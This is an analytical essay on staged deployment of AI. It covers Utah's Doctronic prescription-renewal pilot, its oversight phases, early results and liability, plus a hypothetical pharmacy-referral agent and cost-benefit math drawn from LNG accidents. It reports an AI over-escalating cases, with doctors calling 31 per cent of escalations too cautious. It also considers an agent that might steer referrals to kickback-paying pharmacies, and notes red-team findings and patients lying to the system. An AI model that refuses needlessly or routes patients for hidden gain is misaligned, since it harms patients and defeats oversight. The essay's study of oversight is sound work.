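A prescription renewal has fewer safeguards than a gas plant, which can put clamps, alarms and a safety system between an AI's mistake and an accident. Once the order reaches the pharmacy, only the pharmacist and the patient can catch a mistake, so it matters a great deal when doctors stop checking each order first. Utah is testing AI renewals with Doctronic, a New York telehealth company. *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*, in Becker's Hospital Review, cites a Politico report that this is the first known American effort to rely on AI alone for renewals.

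### What Utah and Doctronic agreed

Utah's legislature created the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in 2024. The Office can suspend particular state rules for a company that wants to test an AI product, but only together with the agency that regulates the field, according to the Office's *Frequently Asked Questions*. For Doctronic, that agency was the Division of Professional Licensing. The Office's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out the terms. Despite the word "draft", the two agencies' directors and Doctronic's chief executive signed it in October 2025. The service started in December, and the state announced it on 6 January 2026.

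A patient opens a free account, proves their identity through an outside verification company, and photographs the pill bottle or an old label. The software reads the drug and dose, checks that the name matches, and queries Surescripts, a network that supplies pharmacy dispensing records. If Surescripts shows a more recent prescription with a different dose or schedule, the case goes to a clinician licensed in Utah.

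Otherwise the AI asks the patient why they take the drug, whether it works, what side effects they have noticed, what else they take, whether they have had any new illnesses, and whether they have had the blood tests the drug calls for. If the answers fit clinical guidelines, it approves a supply for 30, 60 or 90 days. It can't start a new drug, change a treatment plan or renew a controlled substance, such as an opioid.

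The AI has to escalate cases that are complex, contradictory or possibly dangerous. The agreement refers to "predetermined safety thresholds" for escalation but doesn't define them. The patient can ask for a doctor at any point. The pharmacist can see that an AI issued the renewal and can send it back to a Doctronic doctor.

The permitted list has about 190 drugs. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) describes it as excluding injectables, short courses of antibiotics and drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. The last exclusion is doubtful, because the list includes lisinopril, which requires potassium tests, and levothyroxine, a thyroid hormone whose dose doctors adjust using blood tests.

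The lisinopril patient described earlier, whose last potassium test was 14 months ago, could therefore use this service. Surescripts would show that pharmacies had dispensed her tablets, but it would not show her test results. The AI would have to ask her about the test, and she might misremember its date.

### Three phases without pass marks

| Phase | Patients | What doctors review | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
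| One | First 250 | Every renewal, before it reaches the pharmacy | Supervised mode |
| Two | Next 1,000 | Every renewal, afterwards | Autonomous mode |
| Three | Everyone after that | 5–10% of renewals each month | Autonomous mode |

Some press accounts describe the phases differently from the signed agreement. Becker's Hospital Review and Medical Economics (2026) reported that doctors would check the first 250 prescriptions in each drug class. The agreement lists at least nine classes, so doctors would check at least 2,250 prescriptions in advance. Under the signed terms, however, 250 is the total number of patients across all drugs. If five of them took blood thinners and all five renewals were sound, the upper limit on the error rate for blood thinners would still be 45 per cent.

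Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that doctors sample 10 per cent of cases in phase two, but the agreement requires them to review every case in that phase. The agreement sets no deadline for these reviews. A review three weeks later would come too late for a patient who had a serious reaction in the first week.

The agreement's benchmarks for phase one include the share of requests the AI approves, how often doctors agree with it, and how often the order reaches the pharmacy. Later phases add requests for a human, patient satisfaction and speed. None of these benchmarks has a pass mark, and none counts serious errors, although Doctronic must report complaints and any harm it learns of. It is also unclear whether a higher approval rate is better, since a system that approved every request would score 100 per cent.

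The agreement also doesn't name anyone who must sign before phase two begins. In an April 2026 letter, the state wrote that Doctronic must first demonstrate "consistent safety", but again gave no number. The Office can still refuse, but without criteria written in advance, outsiders can't tell whether it held Doctronic to a fixed standard or chose one after seeing the results.

The agreement also does not require Doctronic to freeze its software. In its proposal, which forms part of the agreement, the company promises regular updates and says it will use clinical outcomes to train the AI. The 250 patients could therefore have used several versions.

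#### The missing shadow phase

Doctronic put its first Utah patients straight into supervised mode. The main evidence it offered beforehand was a study of 500 urgent-care telehealth visits, and the company's two founders were among the study's authors. The AI's top diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81 per cent of cases, and its treatment plan agreed with the clinician's in 99.2 per cent. Deseret News (2026) listed the 99.2 per cent figure among the key points of its launch report.

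That study tested a different task from renewing prescriptions. Urgent care patients come in with a new complaint that the clinician has to diagnose. For a renewal, the diagnosis is usually settled, and the danger is that something has changed since then that the patient may not think to mention. Many of the differing diagnoses in the study also seem to have led to the same treatment, because the diagnoses differed in about 95 cases and the plans in only four.

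A new service has no existing renewals to observe, which partly excuses omitting a shadow run. But Doctronic could have had its doctors decide on each of the first 250 patients before seeing the AI's answer. Patients would have received an ordinary doctor's decision, and the company could have compared the AI's answers with independent judgements. Doctors had to look at every case anyway, so this would have added little work.

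Each order also names a prescriber. The Division agreed not to discipline clinicians merely for being named on the AI's renewals, provided they don't deal with the patient directly, but patients keep their right to sue. From phase two onwards, the named doctor may not have seen the case when the order went out. In those cases the name isn't sign-off in the sense used here, because the doctor hasn't approved the order.

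### The first results

In May 2026, the state published results from the first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72 per cent of cases and escalated the other 28 per cent. The first doctor to review a recommendation agreed with it 91 per cent of the time, and either the first or a second doctor agreed 97 per cent of the time. Doctors considered 31 per cent of the escalations too cautious. The table shows these results per 1,000 requests.

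| Result | Requests out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| AI recommends renewal; first doctor agrees | 655 |
| AI recommends renewal; only the second doctor agrees | 43 |
| AI recommends renewal; neither doctor agrees | 22 |
| AI escalates; doctor agrees | 193 |
| AI escalates; doctor finds it too cautious | 87 |

The 97 per cent figure is biased upward because only the disputed recommendations received a second review, which could raise the score but not lower it. If second doctors had also reviewed the 655 undisputed renewals and objected to 5 per cent of them, they would have found about 33 more doubtful cases, compared with the 22 that both doctors questioned. A fair test would send a random sample of all the recommendations to a second doctor who doesn't know what the first decided.

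*Healthcare AI*, the State of Utah's slides for the medical licensing board, reports that doctors agreed with the AI as often as with each other. This would be encouraging if two doctors had independently judged the same random cases, but the slides contain no figures for the comparison. In the disputed cases, the second doctor overruled the first about two times in three, which suggests that some of the 9 per cent disagreement came from differences between doctors.

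Fierce Healthcare calls the sample small, but neither its article nor TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* gives the number of cases. If the 91 per cent came from 180 recommendations, for example, the 95 per cent confidence interval would run from about 86 to 94 per cent. The results also came from Doctronic's own doctors.

About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy wrote on its *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page that neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious incident. Doctronic had rated the possible harm in cases where its doctors disagreed with the AI, and it rated none above "minor-to-moderate risk". Those ratings exclude cases where the doctor and the AI made the same mistake. Incident reports probably also miss some harm, because a patient who goes to hospital with a bleed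 may not connect it with an online renewal.

According to the same update, an outside red team, a group that deliberately tries to make a system misbehave, found potential vulnerabilities. The Office concluded that the safeguards make harm to typical users unlikely and that hard stops prevent the AI from dispensing controlled substances without authorisation. The conclusion about typical users doesn't cover people who lie to get a drug. Some of them might want a drug that isn't a controlled substance but is still dangerous for them, and a doctor who reads only their typed answers may not notice the lie either.

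The state has since started an independent evaluation, but no results appear to be public.

#### What happens if the system becomes less cautious?

Adam Oskowitz, a Doctronic co-founder, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could tune the system to approve more renewals where it had been too cautious. Patients would benefit, because an unnecessary escalation can delay treatment. The Office welcomed the caution and said it was in no hurry to reduce it.

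Looser rules would probably also let the system renew some requests it had been right to escalate. Suppose that, out of every 1,000 requests, a tuned system renewed 60 of the 87 it had escalated needlessly and 10 of the 193 it had escalated correctly. One in seven of the additional renewals would then be a case that a doctor thought needed attention. In phase one a doctor could still stop all ten, but in phase three at least nine in ten renewals would have no doctor's review. The company should therefore make such changes while every order still needs approval, and start a new count afterwards.

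### What the reviewing doctor can't see

The doctors who found renewals appropriate based that judgment on the information the AI had gathered. If a patient didn't mention a new kidney diagnosis and the AI had no access to their medical record, the doctor would see the same incomplete case as the AI. Doctors who withheld agreement wanted more information, such as laboratory results.

The Office examined this problem in its May memorandum. A full record can contain test results, blood-pressure trends, allergies, hospital discharge notes and a doctor's reasons for stopping a drug, while Surescripts mainly shows what pharmacies have dispensed. The Office considered whether to forbid Doctronic to renew prescriptions without either the record or a free video appointment, require it to offer both and note why a patient declined, or change nothing.

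The Office recommended the offer, arguing that ordinary practice often falls short of the stricter standard too. Utah pharmacists may dispense an emergency refill from their own records, telehealth doctors renew drugs for patients they have never met, and in busy clinics a covering doctor may approve requests with little individual review. About 22 per cent of Utah adults have no primary care provider, so a strict rule could exclude some of the people who have most trouble getting a renewal. The Office also cites an estimate that links missed medication to about 125,000 American deaths a year, though only some of these would involve difficulty renewing a prescription.

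The memorandum also contains the best reply to this argument. The Office concedes that emergency doctors can examine their patients and that local pharmacists may know theirs, whereas Doctronic's AI has only a typed conversation. It also concedes that records are most useful in treating chronic disease, which is what the pilot covers. The Office claims that the drug list already leaves out the drugs for which records matter most, but this is hard to reconcile with its other proposals, which would require recent blood tests for several drugs on the list.

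Those proposals are more convincing than the general argument. The Office wanted Doctronic to remove flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeat, and preferably all drugs of its type. Patients on the blood thinners apixaban or rivaroxaban, or on clopidogrel, which prevents clots in another way, would answer questions about bleeding, recent surgery and painkillers before each renewal. Those who gave a worrying answer would see a doctor. All of these patients would also need current test results on file and a doctor's visit at about 90 days. For chlorthalidone, which makes the body lose salt and water, the Office wanted a blood test within 30 days of the first renewal. Lisinopril could have a similar rule.

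It isn't clear how many of the proposals took effect. The slides for the licensing board list better record requirements, clearer liability terms and the removal of one drug as improvements to the pilot. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026) reports that two drugs were removed. No signed amendment to the agreement appears to be public.

### The dispute with the Medical Licensing Board

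On 20 April 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately, in a letter signed by 11 of its 14 members. They objected that the board had learned of the agreement only after the system was live. They also argued that each renewal is a chance to adjust a dose, notice a side effect or stop a drug that no longer helps, so renewals are not mostly clerical. Daniel Aaron, a physician and legal scholar at the University of Utah, gave an example in Straight Arrow News' *Paging Dr. Algorithm*: a patient who comes for a renewal might mention a headache or a rash, and a clinician then has to work out whether the drug is causing it.

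The state refused the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), the directors of the Office and the Division replied that a licensed doctor was reviewing every renewal, that several medical professionals had vetted the plan before launch, and that the state could change or cancel the pilot if Doctronic missed the safety benchmarks. They also pointed out that the board is advisory and should have acted in a public meeting, but they invited it to review the data and future proposals.

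This is a reasonable answer to the demand for immediate suspension, since a pilot is much less risky when doctors approve every order, but it is a weaker answer to the objection about phase two. The American College of Physicians, a professional body for internal medicine doctors, acknowledged the current review in its own letter to the board's chair, but was concerned about any proposal to let an AI approve renewals without a doctor reviewing them at the time. A better compromise than suspension would have been to require a doctor chosen by the board to sign off on the move to phase two.

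Utah can waive only its own rules, so the agreement leaves federal law in force. But the US Food and Drug Administration has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

#### Who is liable, and for which system?

Michelle Mello, a health law scholar at Stanford, criticised the contract in *JAMA Health Forum* as unclear about Doctronic's accountability if the AI's errors injure patients, TechTarget reports. The company had malpractice insurance that was supposed to hold the AI to a doctor's standard. But in Doctronic's public terms of service, the Office found a statement that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and a cap on damages of $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The Office proposed deleting the statement and lifting the cap for renewals.

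Mello also warned of scope creep, in which a company gradually changes a product after approval without facing the same scrutiny again. Doctronic has already said it hopes to add drugs, possibly including injectables for diabetes. The agreement bars the AI from renewing anything outside the attached list and requires the Office's written approval for changes to the proposal, but a new model that handles the same drugs might not count as such a change. The slides for the licensing board now list Mello among the state's healthcare AI advisers. Eric Bressman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania, has argued in *Health Affairs* for a more lasting arrangement, a system of licences for AI.

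#### Where the pilot stands

The agreement was due to end on 24 October 2026. It allowed one extension of up to 12 months, which Doctronic had to request at least 30 days before that date. It is unclear whether the company did so or whether the state agreed.

The pilot was still in phase one in October 2026, about ten months after launch, when Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026) reported that doctors had to approve every renewal. The phase was meant to cover 250 patients. Either few people had used the service or the state had held it back, and these explanations would have very different implications for how well the gate works.

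### How Utah's other pilots differ

Utah's later agreements suggest some of what it has learned. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) describes a second renewal service, from August AI, for adults on stable long-term treatment. Like Doctronic, it compares each request with Surescripts data, and it also screens patients for suicidal thoughts. Licensed prescribers check every renewal in advance at first, and only afterwards in later phases. HealthDay reports that August AI needs the regulators' written approval before it reduces human oversight. The regulators can therefore refuse a change of phase that might otherwise happen once enough patients had used the service.

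Nolla Health's pilot goes further in one respect, because its AI can write new prescriptions. Patients scan their faces with a phone, and the software grades their acne and chooses among eight creams and gels. Doctors approve prescriptions for the first 100 patients in advance, review those for the next 400 weekly, and then review at least 10 per cent every month. These numbers are smaller than Doctronic's, which is defensible for drugs whose likely side effects are redness and peeling but would not be for blood thinners. The weekly deadline is better than a later review with no specified date.

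Nolla was also the first company to meet the licensing board before approval, and a doctor chosen by the board will oversee Nolla's reviews. This addresses much of the board's complaint about Doctronic.

Legion Health, which provides psychiatric care online, has an agreement of the same legal type. The Utah Department of Commerce describes it as a controlled 12-month test and stresses that it is not an endorsement. Psychiatric renewals need especially careful escalation, because a patient whose depression is worsening may give short, reassuring answers, and no blood test would reveal the decline.

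Utah has also signed agreements with two large health systems, Intermountain Health and University of Utah Health, according to KPCW's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026). The agreements cover data privacy and AI governance and allow the health systems to test tools and report their findings. Hospitals and clinics like these would be a better place to begin a renewal system than a stand-alone website, because they hold the patients' records and their doctors already renew prescriptions every day. An AI could therefore run in shadow mode on real requests before any patient depended on it.

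### Staging a specialty-pharmacy referral

A specialty-pharmacy referral involves less clinical judgement than a renewal but more separate steps, and an error in one step can carry over into the next. In an invented example, a clinic faxes 14 pages for Maria Lopez, who needs the leukaemia drug imatinib. The pages include the prescription, a doctor's notes, laboratory results and a copy of her insurance card. An AI agent reads them, finds her record, checks what is missing and sends the case to the right team. Each of these steps can be at a different stage of deployment.

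| Step | Most serious error | What shadow mode tests | What supervised mode tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the fax | Wrong drug or dose | Accuracy for each field, against a careful human reading | Whether staff notice a misread dose |
| Matching the patient | Papers go into another patient's record | False matches, especially between people with similar names | Whether staff check more than the name |
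| Checking completeness | A missing document passes as present | Missed gaps and false alarms | Whether messages to clinics get the right document |
| Routing | An urgent case waits in an ordinary queue | Agreement with experts on queue and urgency | Time until the right person acts |

#### Reading the fax

Imatinib comes in tablets of 100 and 400 milligrams, so a smudged digit can turn one plausible prescription into another. Even if an agent reads each of 20 fields correctly 99 per cent of the time, only about 82 per cent of referrals will have every field right, assuming its errors are independent. The team should score each field separately and set a much stricter error limit for the drug and dose than for the clinic's fax number.

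In shadow mode, the agent's reading of each fax is logged while staff type the details as usual. Staff also make errors, so another person rereads the original wherever the two differ, as well as a sample where they agree. The test should include crooked and faint pages, even those nobody could reasonably read, so that the team learns what the agent does with them. The right action is often to escalate the page, and the score should reward this.

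Supervised mode creates a new risk that the agent's reading can bias the technician's. A technician who sees "400 mg" next to a blurred image is likely to read the blur as a 4. To prevent this, the software can have her type the drug and dose she sees before it shows the agent's reading. This takes a few seconds, and if the two readings differ, someone can phone the clinic.

#### Matching the patient

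The agent can miss Ms Lopez's existing record and create a duplicate, which causes delay and confusion. It can also put her papers into someone else's record. That can send her drug to the wrong person or hide her allergies from the pharmacist, and it may breach privacy law.

Name and date of birth are weaker identifiers than they seem. If a pharmacy has 100,000 patients with birth dates spread evenly over 70 years, about four patients will share each date. If one patient in 100 has the surname Lopez, about one Lopez in 25 will share a birth date with another Lopez. Some of these will also share a first name or initial, and twins in one household can also share an address.

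An ordinary shadow run would contain few pairs of patients with nearly identical names, so a good overall score could come almost entirely from easy matches. The team should search its records for such pairs and add referrals for them to the test. In supervised mode, the screen should show every plausible candidate, not only the agent's top match, and require the technician to confirm another identifier, such as the telephone or insurance number. The agent could later match patients on its own if several identifiers agree exactly and no other record comes close. Merging two existing records should still require a person, because separating them again can be hard.

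#### Checking completeness

The agent now compares the papers with a list of what the pharmacy and the insurer require. For Ms Lopez, the insurer might want proof of the type of leukaemia before it agrees to pay. A page headed "laboratory results" isn't enough, because it might be out of date, report the wrong test or belong to another patient whose papers went through the same fax machine.

In shadow mode, the team has to score the agent against the referral papers as they were when it read them, before staff corrected anything, because using the insurer's decision as the reference standard can mislead. If the agent wrongly calls a referral complete, and a technician notices the gap and obtains the missing result, the insurer will approve the claim and the log would suggest that the agent had been right.

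Supervised mode can test the message asking the clinic for the missing result, which shadow mode has to block. Staff approve each message, and the team measures how often the clinic replies with the right document and how long it takes. These requests are probably the best part of the process to move into autonomous mode first, because an unnecessary one wastes a few minutes of a nurse's time, and she can ignore it or say that she has already sent the page. The message must still go to a verified number for the right clinic, and a cap on repeat requests would prevent a faulty agent from sending the same one 50 times.

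#### Routing the case

Finally, the agent decides who should handle the referral next. It sends questions about dose to a pharmacist and questions about payment to the insurance team. Sometimes the case has to go to another pharmacy, because the insurer requires it or the manufacturer supplies the drug through only a few pharmacies. The routing rules must not favour a pharmacy because it pays for referrals, since that can break US anti-kickback law.

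Most routing errors cause delays, and the harm depends on how long the patient can wait. A day in the wrong queue hardly matters if Ms Lopez has three weeks of tablets left, but it matters if she took the last one this morning. Experts should therefore judge urgency as well as destination, and the team should count urgent cases that the agent treated as routine separately from other errors. The team can count these cases in shadow mode, but can't tell whether the new queues would shorten the wait, because staff are still working from the old ones.

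#### Testing the steps together

Suppose the agent gets the four steps right 98, 99, 97 and 98 per cent of the time. If the errors are independent, about 92 per cent of referrals will have no errors. But one error can cause others. If the agent misreads Ms Lopez's date of birth, it may fail to find her record, create a new one, conclude that her laboratory result is missing and ask the clinic for a document that the pharmacy has had for a month. Counting each mistake separately would give three or four errors, although only the first needs fixing.

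The team can find the cause by running each step twice in shadow mode, once with the agent's own output from the previous step and once with the correct output. If the completeness check works only with the correct output, the error comes from an earlier step. The results can also justify having different steps at different stages. For example, the agent might send requests for missing documents by itself while a technician still approves every match.

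A pharmacist checks the prescription before dispensing, and that check should remain whatever stage the other steps reach. It protects Ms Lopez from a misread dose only if the pharmacist looks at the original fax. If the screen shows only the agent's "400 mg", the pharmacist can confirm that 400 mg is a normal dose of imatinib without discovering that her doctor wrote 100 mg.

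## Does the cost of harm justify the overhead?

A stage costs money to run and postpones whatever good the AI would do. It pays for itself if the harm it is likely to prevent outweighs both costs:

Δp × H > C + D

Here Δp is how much the stage lowers the probability of a harm, H is the cost of that harm, C is the cost of running the stage, and D is the cost of the delay.

Whether the stage justifies its overhead often depends more on Δp, the reduction in the probability of harm, than on H, the cost of that harm. People tend to argue about H because a plant fire or a dead patient is easy to picture. Nobody can measure Δp directly when the harm is rare, so it is easier to calculate how large Δp would have to be for the stage to break even, then ask whether a reduction of that size is believable.

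### Two break-even calculations

Suppose a shadow run at an LNG plant costs $2 million and guards against a $1 billion accident. Ignoring delay, it breaks even if it lowers the probability of the accident by 0.2 percentage points. A six-month delay raises the break-even point only slightly in this case, to 0.23 points. If the AI would save 1.2 megawatts, as in the compressor example, and electricity costs $60 a megawatt-hour, the delay forgoes about $315,000 in savings.

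Even a reduction that small may be impossible at a well-protected plant. In the earlier example, a plant with three independent layers of protection would expect damage once in 10,000 years. That is a 0.1 per cent chance over ten years, so a shadow run could not lower the risk by 0.2 percentage points. If one AI fault could both cause the upset and hide the alarm, the ten-year risk would be about 1 per cent, and a shadow run that removed a fifth of that risk would break even.

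Suppose a doctor who costs $200 an hour takes three minutes to review each prescription renewal. Each review then costs $10. If an injury costs $500,000, review breaks even when it prevents one injury in every 50,000 renewals. A clinic with 20,000 renewals a year would spend $200,000 annually on review, and would have to prevent one injury every two and a half years to break even.

Most errors don't injure anyone, and reviewers miss some of those that would. If doctors catch 80 per cent of serious errors, and one serious error in ten would have injured a patient, review breaks even at a serious error rate of one in 4,000. By the rule of three, it takes about 12,000 clean cases to show that the rate is lower than that. A clinic that stops reviewing after 3,000 clean cases, as in the sample criteria above, has shown only that the rate is below about one in 1,000, and is assuming that it is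 also below one in 4,000. Capping the next phase at 300 renewals limits the harm if that assumption is wrong.

If experts spend five minutes judging each of 3,000 cases in a shadow run, the work takes 250 hours. At the same hourly rate, that costs $50,000, a tenth of the cost of one injury. For a clinic, the main drawback of shadow mode is likely to be the delay.

### What LNG accidents have cost

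AI did not cause either of the accidents below, but they show how large H can be.

On 8 June 2022, a pipe burst at the Freeport LNG export terminal in Texas. According to the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission's page *About this Project*, LNG in the pipe had warmed and expanded, and a pressure relief valve was improperly isolated. The escaping vapour exploded, but nobody was hurt.

Lethcoe's *Freeport LNG Incident Review*, a presentation from the regulator PHMSA, summarises the findings of outside investigators. The plant had no procedure for testing relief valves and no adequate warning that the pipe was getting warmer. Its hazard study had not covered every way of operating the equipment. Staff had changed a tank procedure without following the plant's management-of-change process, and operators were tired. E&E News (2023) reported that company officials had known about problems for days.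 Shadow-testing an AI would have prevented none of this, but the skipped process does show that an approval step offers little protection if staff can bypass it.

The explosion did about $275 million of damage, and the plant stayed shut for about eight months, according to Reuters' *Freeport LNG settles with U.S. EPA over safety failures* (2023). Customers lost more than that. Osaka Gas, a Japanese buyer that also owned part of the operator, recorded a one-off loss of ¥147.7 billion (about $1.1 billion), according to Egypt Oil & Gas' *Japan's Osaka Anticipates Profit Jump in FY2023/2024 after Freeport LNG Resumption*. JERA, another Japanese buyer, expected to lose $751 million, Sharma reported in *Jera to book $751mn loss related to Freeport LNG fire*.

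Adding these figures together would overstate the loss to society, because some of the money customers spent on replacement gas went to other sellers. Reuters' *Regulator to Allow Freeport LNG to Resume Partial Operations in October 2022* (2022) reports that the shutdown also helped raise LNG prices in Europe and Asia while lowering gas prices in the United States. The figures are still evidence that an operator may bear only part of the cost of its own accident. If it bore $300 million of a $1 billion accident, its break-even point for the $2 million shadow run would be 0.67 percentage points instead of 0.2. It might then reject a run that would be worthwhile for society as a whole.

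The fine did little to correct this. In the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA)'s *Consent Agreement and Final Order*, Freeport agreed to pay $163,054, about $1 for every $1,700 of damage, without admitting or denying the allegations. EPA also alleged that by July 2023, more than a year after the explosion, the company had not resolved any of the 12 recommendations from a 2021 hazard analysis. That allegation was based on a rule that applied to the plant's gas pretreatment, so the recommendations may not have concerned the pipe that burst.

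#### Skikda

The explosion at Skikda in Algeria on 19 January 2004 was much worse. In *LNG Production Plant Partially Destroyed*, Marsh (2023) describes the likely sequence. Flammable vapour leaked, probably from a heat exchanger, and a fan drew it into a nearby steam boiler. The boiler exploded and set off a larger explosion that destroyed three of the plant's six production units, killed 27 people and injured 74. Marsh puts the cost at $841 million in 2021 values.

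The cause remains disputed. According to Oil & Gas Journal's *Algerian LNG complex explosion caused by gas pipeline leak*, the official preliminary finding was that a leaking gas pipeline, not a boiler malfunction, caused the explosion. Gas Strategies' *Sonatrach says conjunction of circumstances, not maintenance failure, caused Skikda tragedy* (2004) reports that a vice-president of Sonatrach, the state company that ran the plant, said investigators had found no evidence of poor maintenance. But he had an interest in that conclusion, and Marsh lists poor maintenance among the causes, as does *The Skikda LNG accident* (Ouddai, Chabane and colleagues, 2012).

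Property loss figures also exclude deaths. US transport regulators value a prevented death at roughly $13 million when they assess safety rules. At that value, the 27 deaths would add about $350 million and bring the total to $1.2 billion. Industry loss tables usually exclude deaths too. *100 largest losses in the hydrocarbon industry 1974*, from the insurance broker Marsh, leaves out injuries, deaths, liability claims and business interruption.

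#### How much of this could an AI cause?

A $1 billion accident is therefore realistic for an LNG plant, but a particular AI system may not realistically be able to cause one. A system that can change only a compressor's speed couldn't have trapped LNG in Freeport's pipe. For that system, a wrecked compressor is a better estimate of the worst likely harm.

Suppose the repair costs $20 million and stops a third of production for 30 days. Freeport can liquefy about 2.1 billion cubic feet of gas a day. At an assumed margin of $3 per thousand cubic feet, a third of that is worth $2.1 million a day, so the total loss, including the repair, is $83 million. To break even, the $2 million shadow run would have to lower the probability of damage by 2.4 percentage points, 12 times as much as in the billion-dollar case.

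The run might still pay for itself by preventing smaller, more likely losses. On the same assumptions, shutting down the whole plant unnecessarily for a day would cost $6.3 million, so a run with a one-in-three chance of preventing that would roughly break even. An operator should add up these ordinary losses before citing Skikda to justify the expense.

### What legal failures cost

A bad renewal can injure a patient, while a badly handled referral can break the law without hurting anyone. The table shows who might bear the consequences in Utah's Doctronic pilot and what the state's waiver changes.

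| Who | What they may have to bear | What the waiver changes |
|---|---|---|
| Patient | The injury, and the work of proving a claim | Nothing; every legal remedy remains |
| AI company | Damages, privacy penalties and the cost of defending claims | The licensing agency won't treat AI renewals as unlawful practice while the company keeps to the agreement |
| Named doctor | Malpractice claims | The agency won't discipline a doctor merely for being named on the order |
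| Utah's two agencies | Very little | The company has agreed to cover claims that arise from its work |

The company keeps its protection from the licensing agency only if it follows the safety protocol in the agreement. If it skipped a required review, it could lose the permission the service depends on, even if no patient was harmed. A clinic elsewhere has no such waiver, so it has to establish that the law lets its system send renewals at all.

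#### Malpractice and product liability

A patient who sues for malpractice generally has to show that the care fell below the accepted standard and caused the injury. It is unclear how courts will apply that standard to an AI's decision. Sheppard Mullin's *Testing the Boundaries of Artificial Intelligence in Care Delivery* describes the liability rules as not yet fully settled and advises providers to assess their own exposure.

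In a lawsuit, a shadow log could help either side. It is evidence of care if the clinic found a fault and fixed it before launch, but it helps the patient's case if the clinic found the fault and launched anyway. Not testing, which some managers may think is safer, also carries legal risk, because a lawyer can ask why the clinic used an untested system on patients.

A patient may also sue the software's maker over a defective product, although American courts have often treated software as a service. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed design-defect claims against the chatbot company Character.AI to proceed, but the parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before the claims reached a jury. A new European Union directive explicitly treats software as a product and covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026.

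A patient's right to sue is worth little if the company can't pay. Companies in Utah's pilots must either carry malpractice insurance that covers the AI or insure themselves, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy. They also may not broadly disclaim liability for medical harm in their terms of use. But a self-insured company pays from its own funds, and a young company with $2 million in the bank can't pay a $5 million judgment in full. The patient would then bear most of the loss, and the company would have less reason to pay for safeguards.

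#### Misdirected records

Privacy laws still apply under Utah's waiver, including HIPAA, the federal law that protects health information. HIPAA penalties depend on how culpable the organisation was. The scale published in August 2024 ran from $141 for an unknowing violation to about $2.1 million a year for repeated violations of one requirement. The amounts rise with inflation. In 2017 a New York hospital group paid $387,200 after staff wrongly faxed a patient's records, including his HIV status, to his employer.

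Some checks are very good value. Suppose a specialty pharmacy handles 100,000 referrals a year and its agent files one in 10,000 under the wrong patient. If a technician paid $30 an hour took ten seconds to confirm a second identifier on each referral, the check would cost about $8,300 a year. If it caught all ten misfiled referrals, that would be about $830 per error caught. Investigating a breach and notifying the patient could easily cost more.

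#### Steering referrals

Kickback law is different because a violation may not look like an error. It is a federal crime to knowingly pay or accept anything of value in return for referring business that Medicare or another federal health programme pays for. Each offence carries a maximum of ten years in prison and a $100,000 fine. The government can also recover three times its loss, plus a penalty of about $14,000 or more for each tainted claim. For 1,000 claims of $10,000 each, that would come to at least $44 million.

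In 2020 Practice Fusion, an electronic records company, agreed to pay $145 million after it took money from an opioid manufacturer to build alerts that encouraged doctors to prescribe opioids.

A shadow run would probably miss an agent that steers prescriptions to a pharmacy that pays for referrals. If the agent sent Ms Lopez's imatinib prescription there, the pharmacy might be able to supply the drug, and an expert would mark the decision as correct. Reviewing individual cases wouldn't reveal the pattern either. The legal signer has to read the contracts and routing rules, then compare where the agent sends similar patients. This takes a few days and doesn't need a longer shadow run.

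### What waiting costs patients

The strongest objection to staging is that people are already coming to harm without the AI. Someone who can't get a renewal may stop taking a drug that prevents a stroke. In its proposal to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic reported that all but five of Utah's counties have a shortage of primary care doctors in at least some areas. A founder of the company told Nolan (*As Utah gives AI the power to prescribe some drugs*, 2026) that its process almost always takes less than 30 minutes. Nobody at a clinic has to take responsibility for the harm caused by waiting, so a gate committee can easily overlook it.

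John Whyte, chief executive of the American Medical Association, argued in the same article that even a small error rate can cause real harm at scale. He is right, but scale multiplies the benefits just as much, so what matters is how harm and benefit compare for each patient.

#### Where the big numbers come from

Supporters of AI renewals often cite $100 billion to $300 billion a year in health spending and 125,000 deaths as the harm from missed medicine in the United States.

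Doctronic's proposal attributes the spending range to a 2017 review from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The highest estimate is three times the lowest, which suggests considerable uncertainty. Pennic (2026), in *Utah Becomes First State to Approve AI System for Prescription Renewals*, gives only the lower number and calls it an avoidable expense. Much of that spending would remain even with faster renewals, because people also miss medicine when they forget it, can't afford it or dislike its side effects.

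The death figure is harder to trace. It was already circulating in the 1990s, and later articles tend to cite one another for it instead of a study that counted deaths, so it is weak evidence about patients today.

Both figures also have a problem of cause and effect, because people who take their medicine reliably may look after themselves better in other ways. In 1980 the Coronary Drug Project, an American trial of heart drugs, reported that among patients given a placebo, about 15 per cent of those who took it reliably died within five years, compared with about 28 per cent of those who did not. The placebo can't have caused the difference, so a simple comparison of patients who do and don't take their medicine will overstate what the medicine does.

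Even after large discounts, though, the quoted figures are too big to dismiss. Utah has about 1 per cent of the American population. If 5 per cent of the harm comes from difficulty getting renewals and AI could prevent half of that, the figures imply that it could prevent about 31 deaths and $25 million to $75 million in costs a year in Utah. If the true figures were only a tenth as large, AI could still prevent about three deaths a year.

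But a new service can't prevent all of that at once. If it reaches 1 per cent of the people who need it in its first six months, a six-month delay loses only 1 per cent of the possible benefit for that period. Delay therefore does the least harm before the first gate, when few people would have used the service, and the most once a good system is ready to serve everyone.

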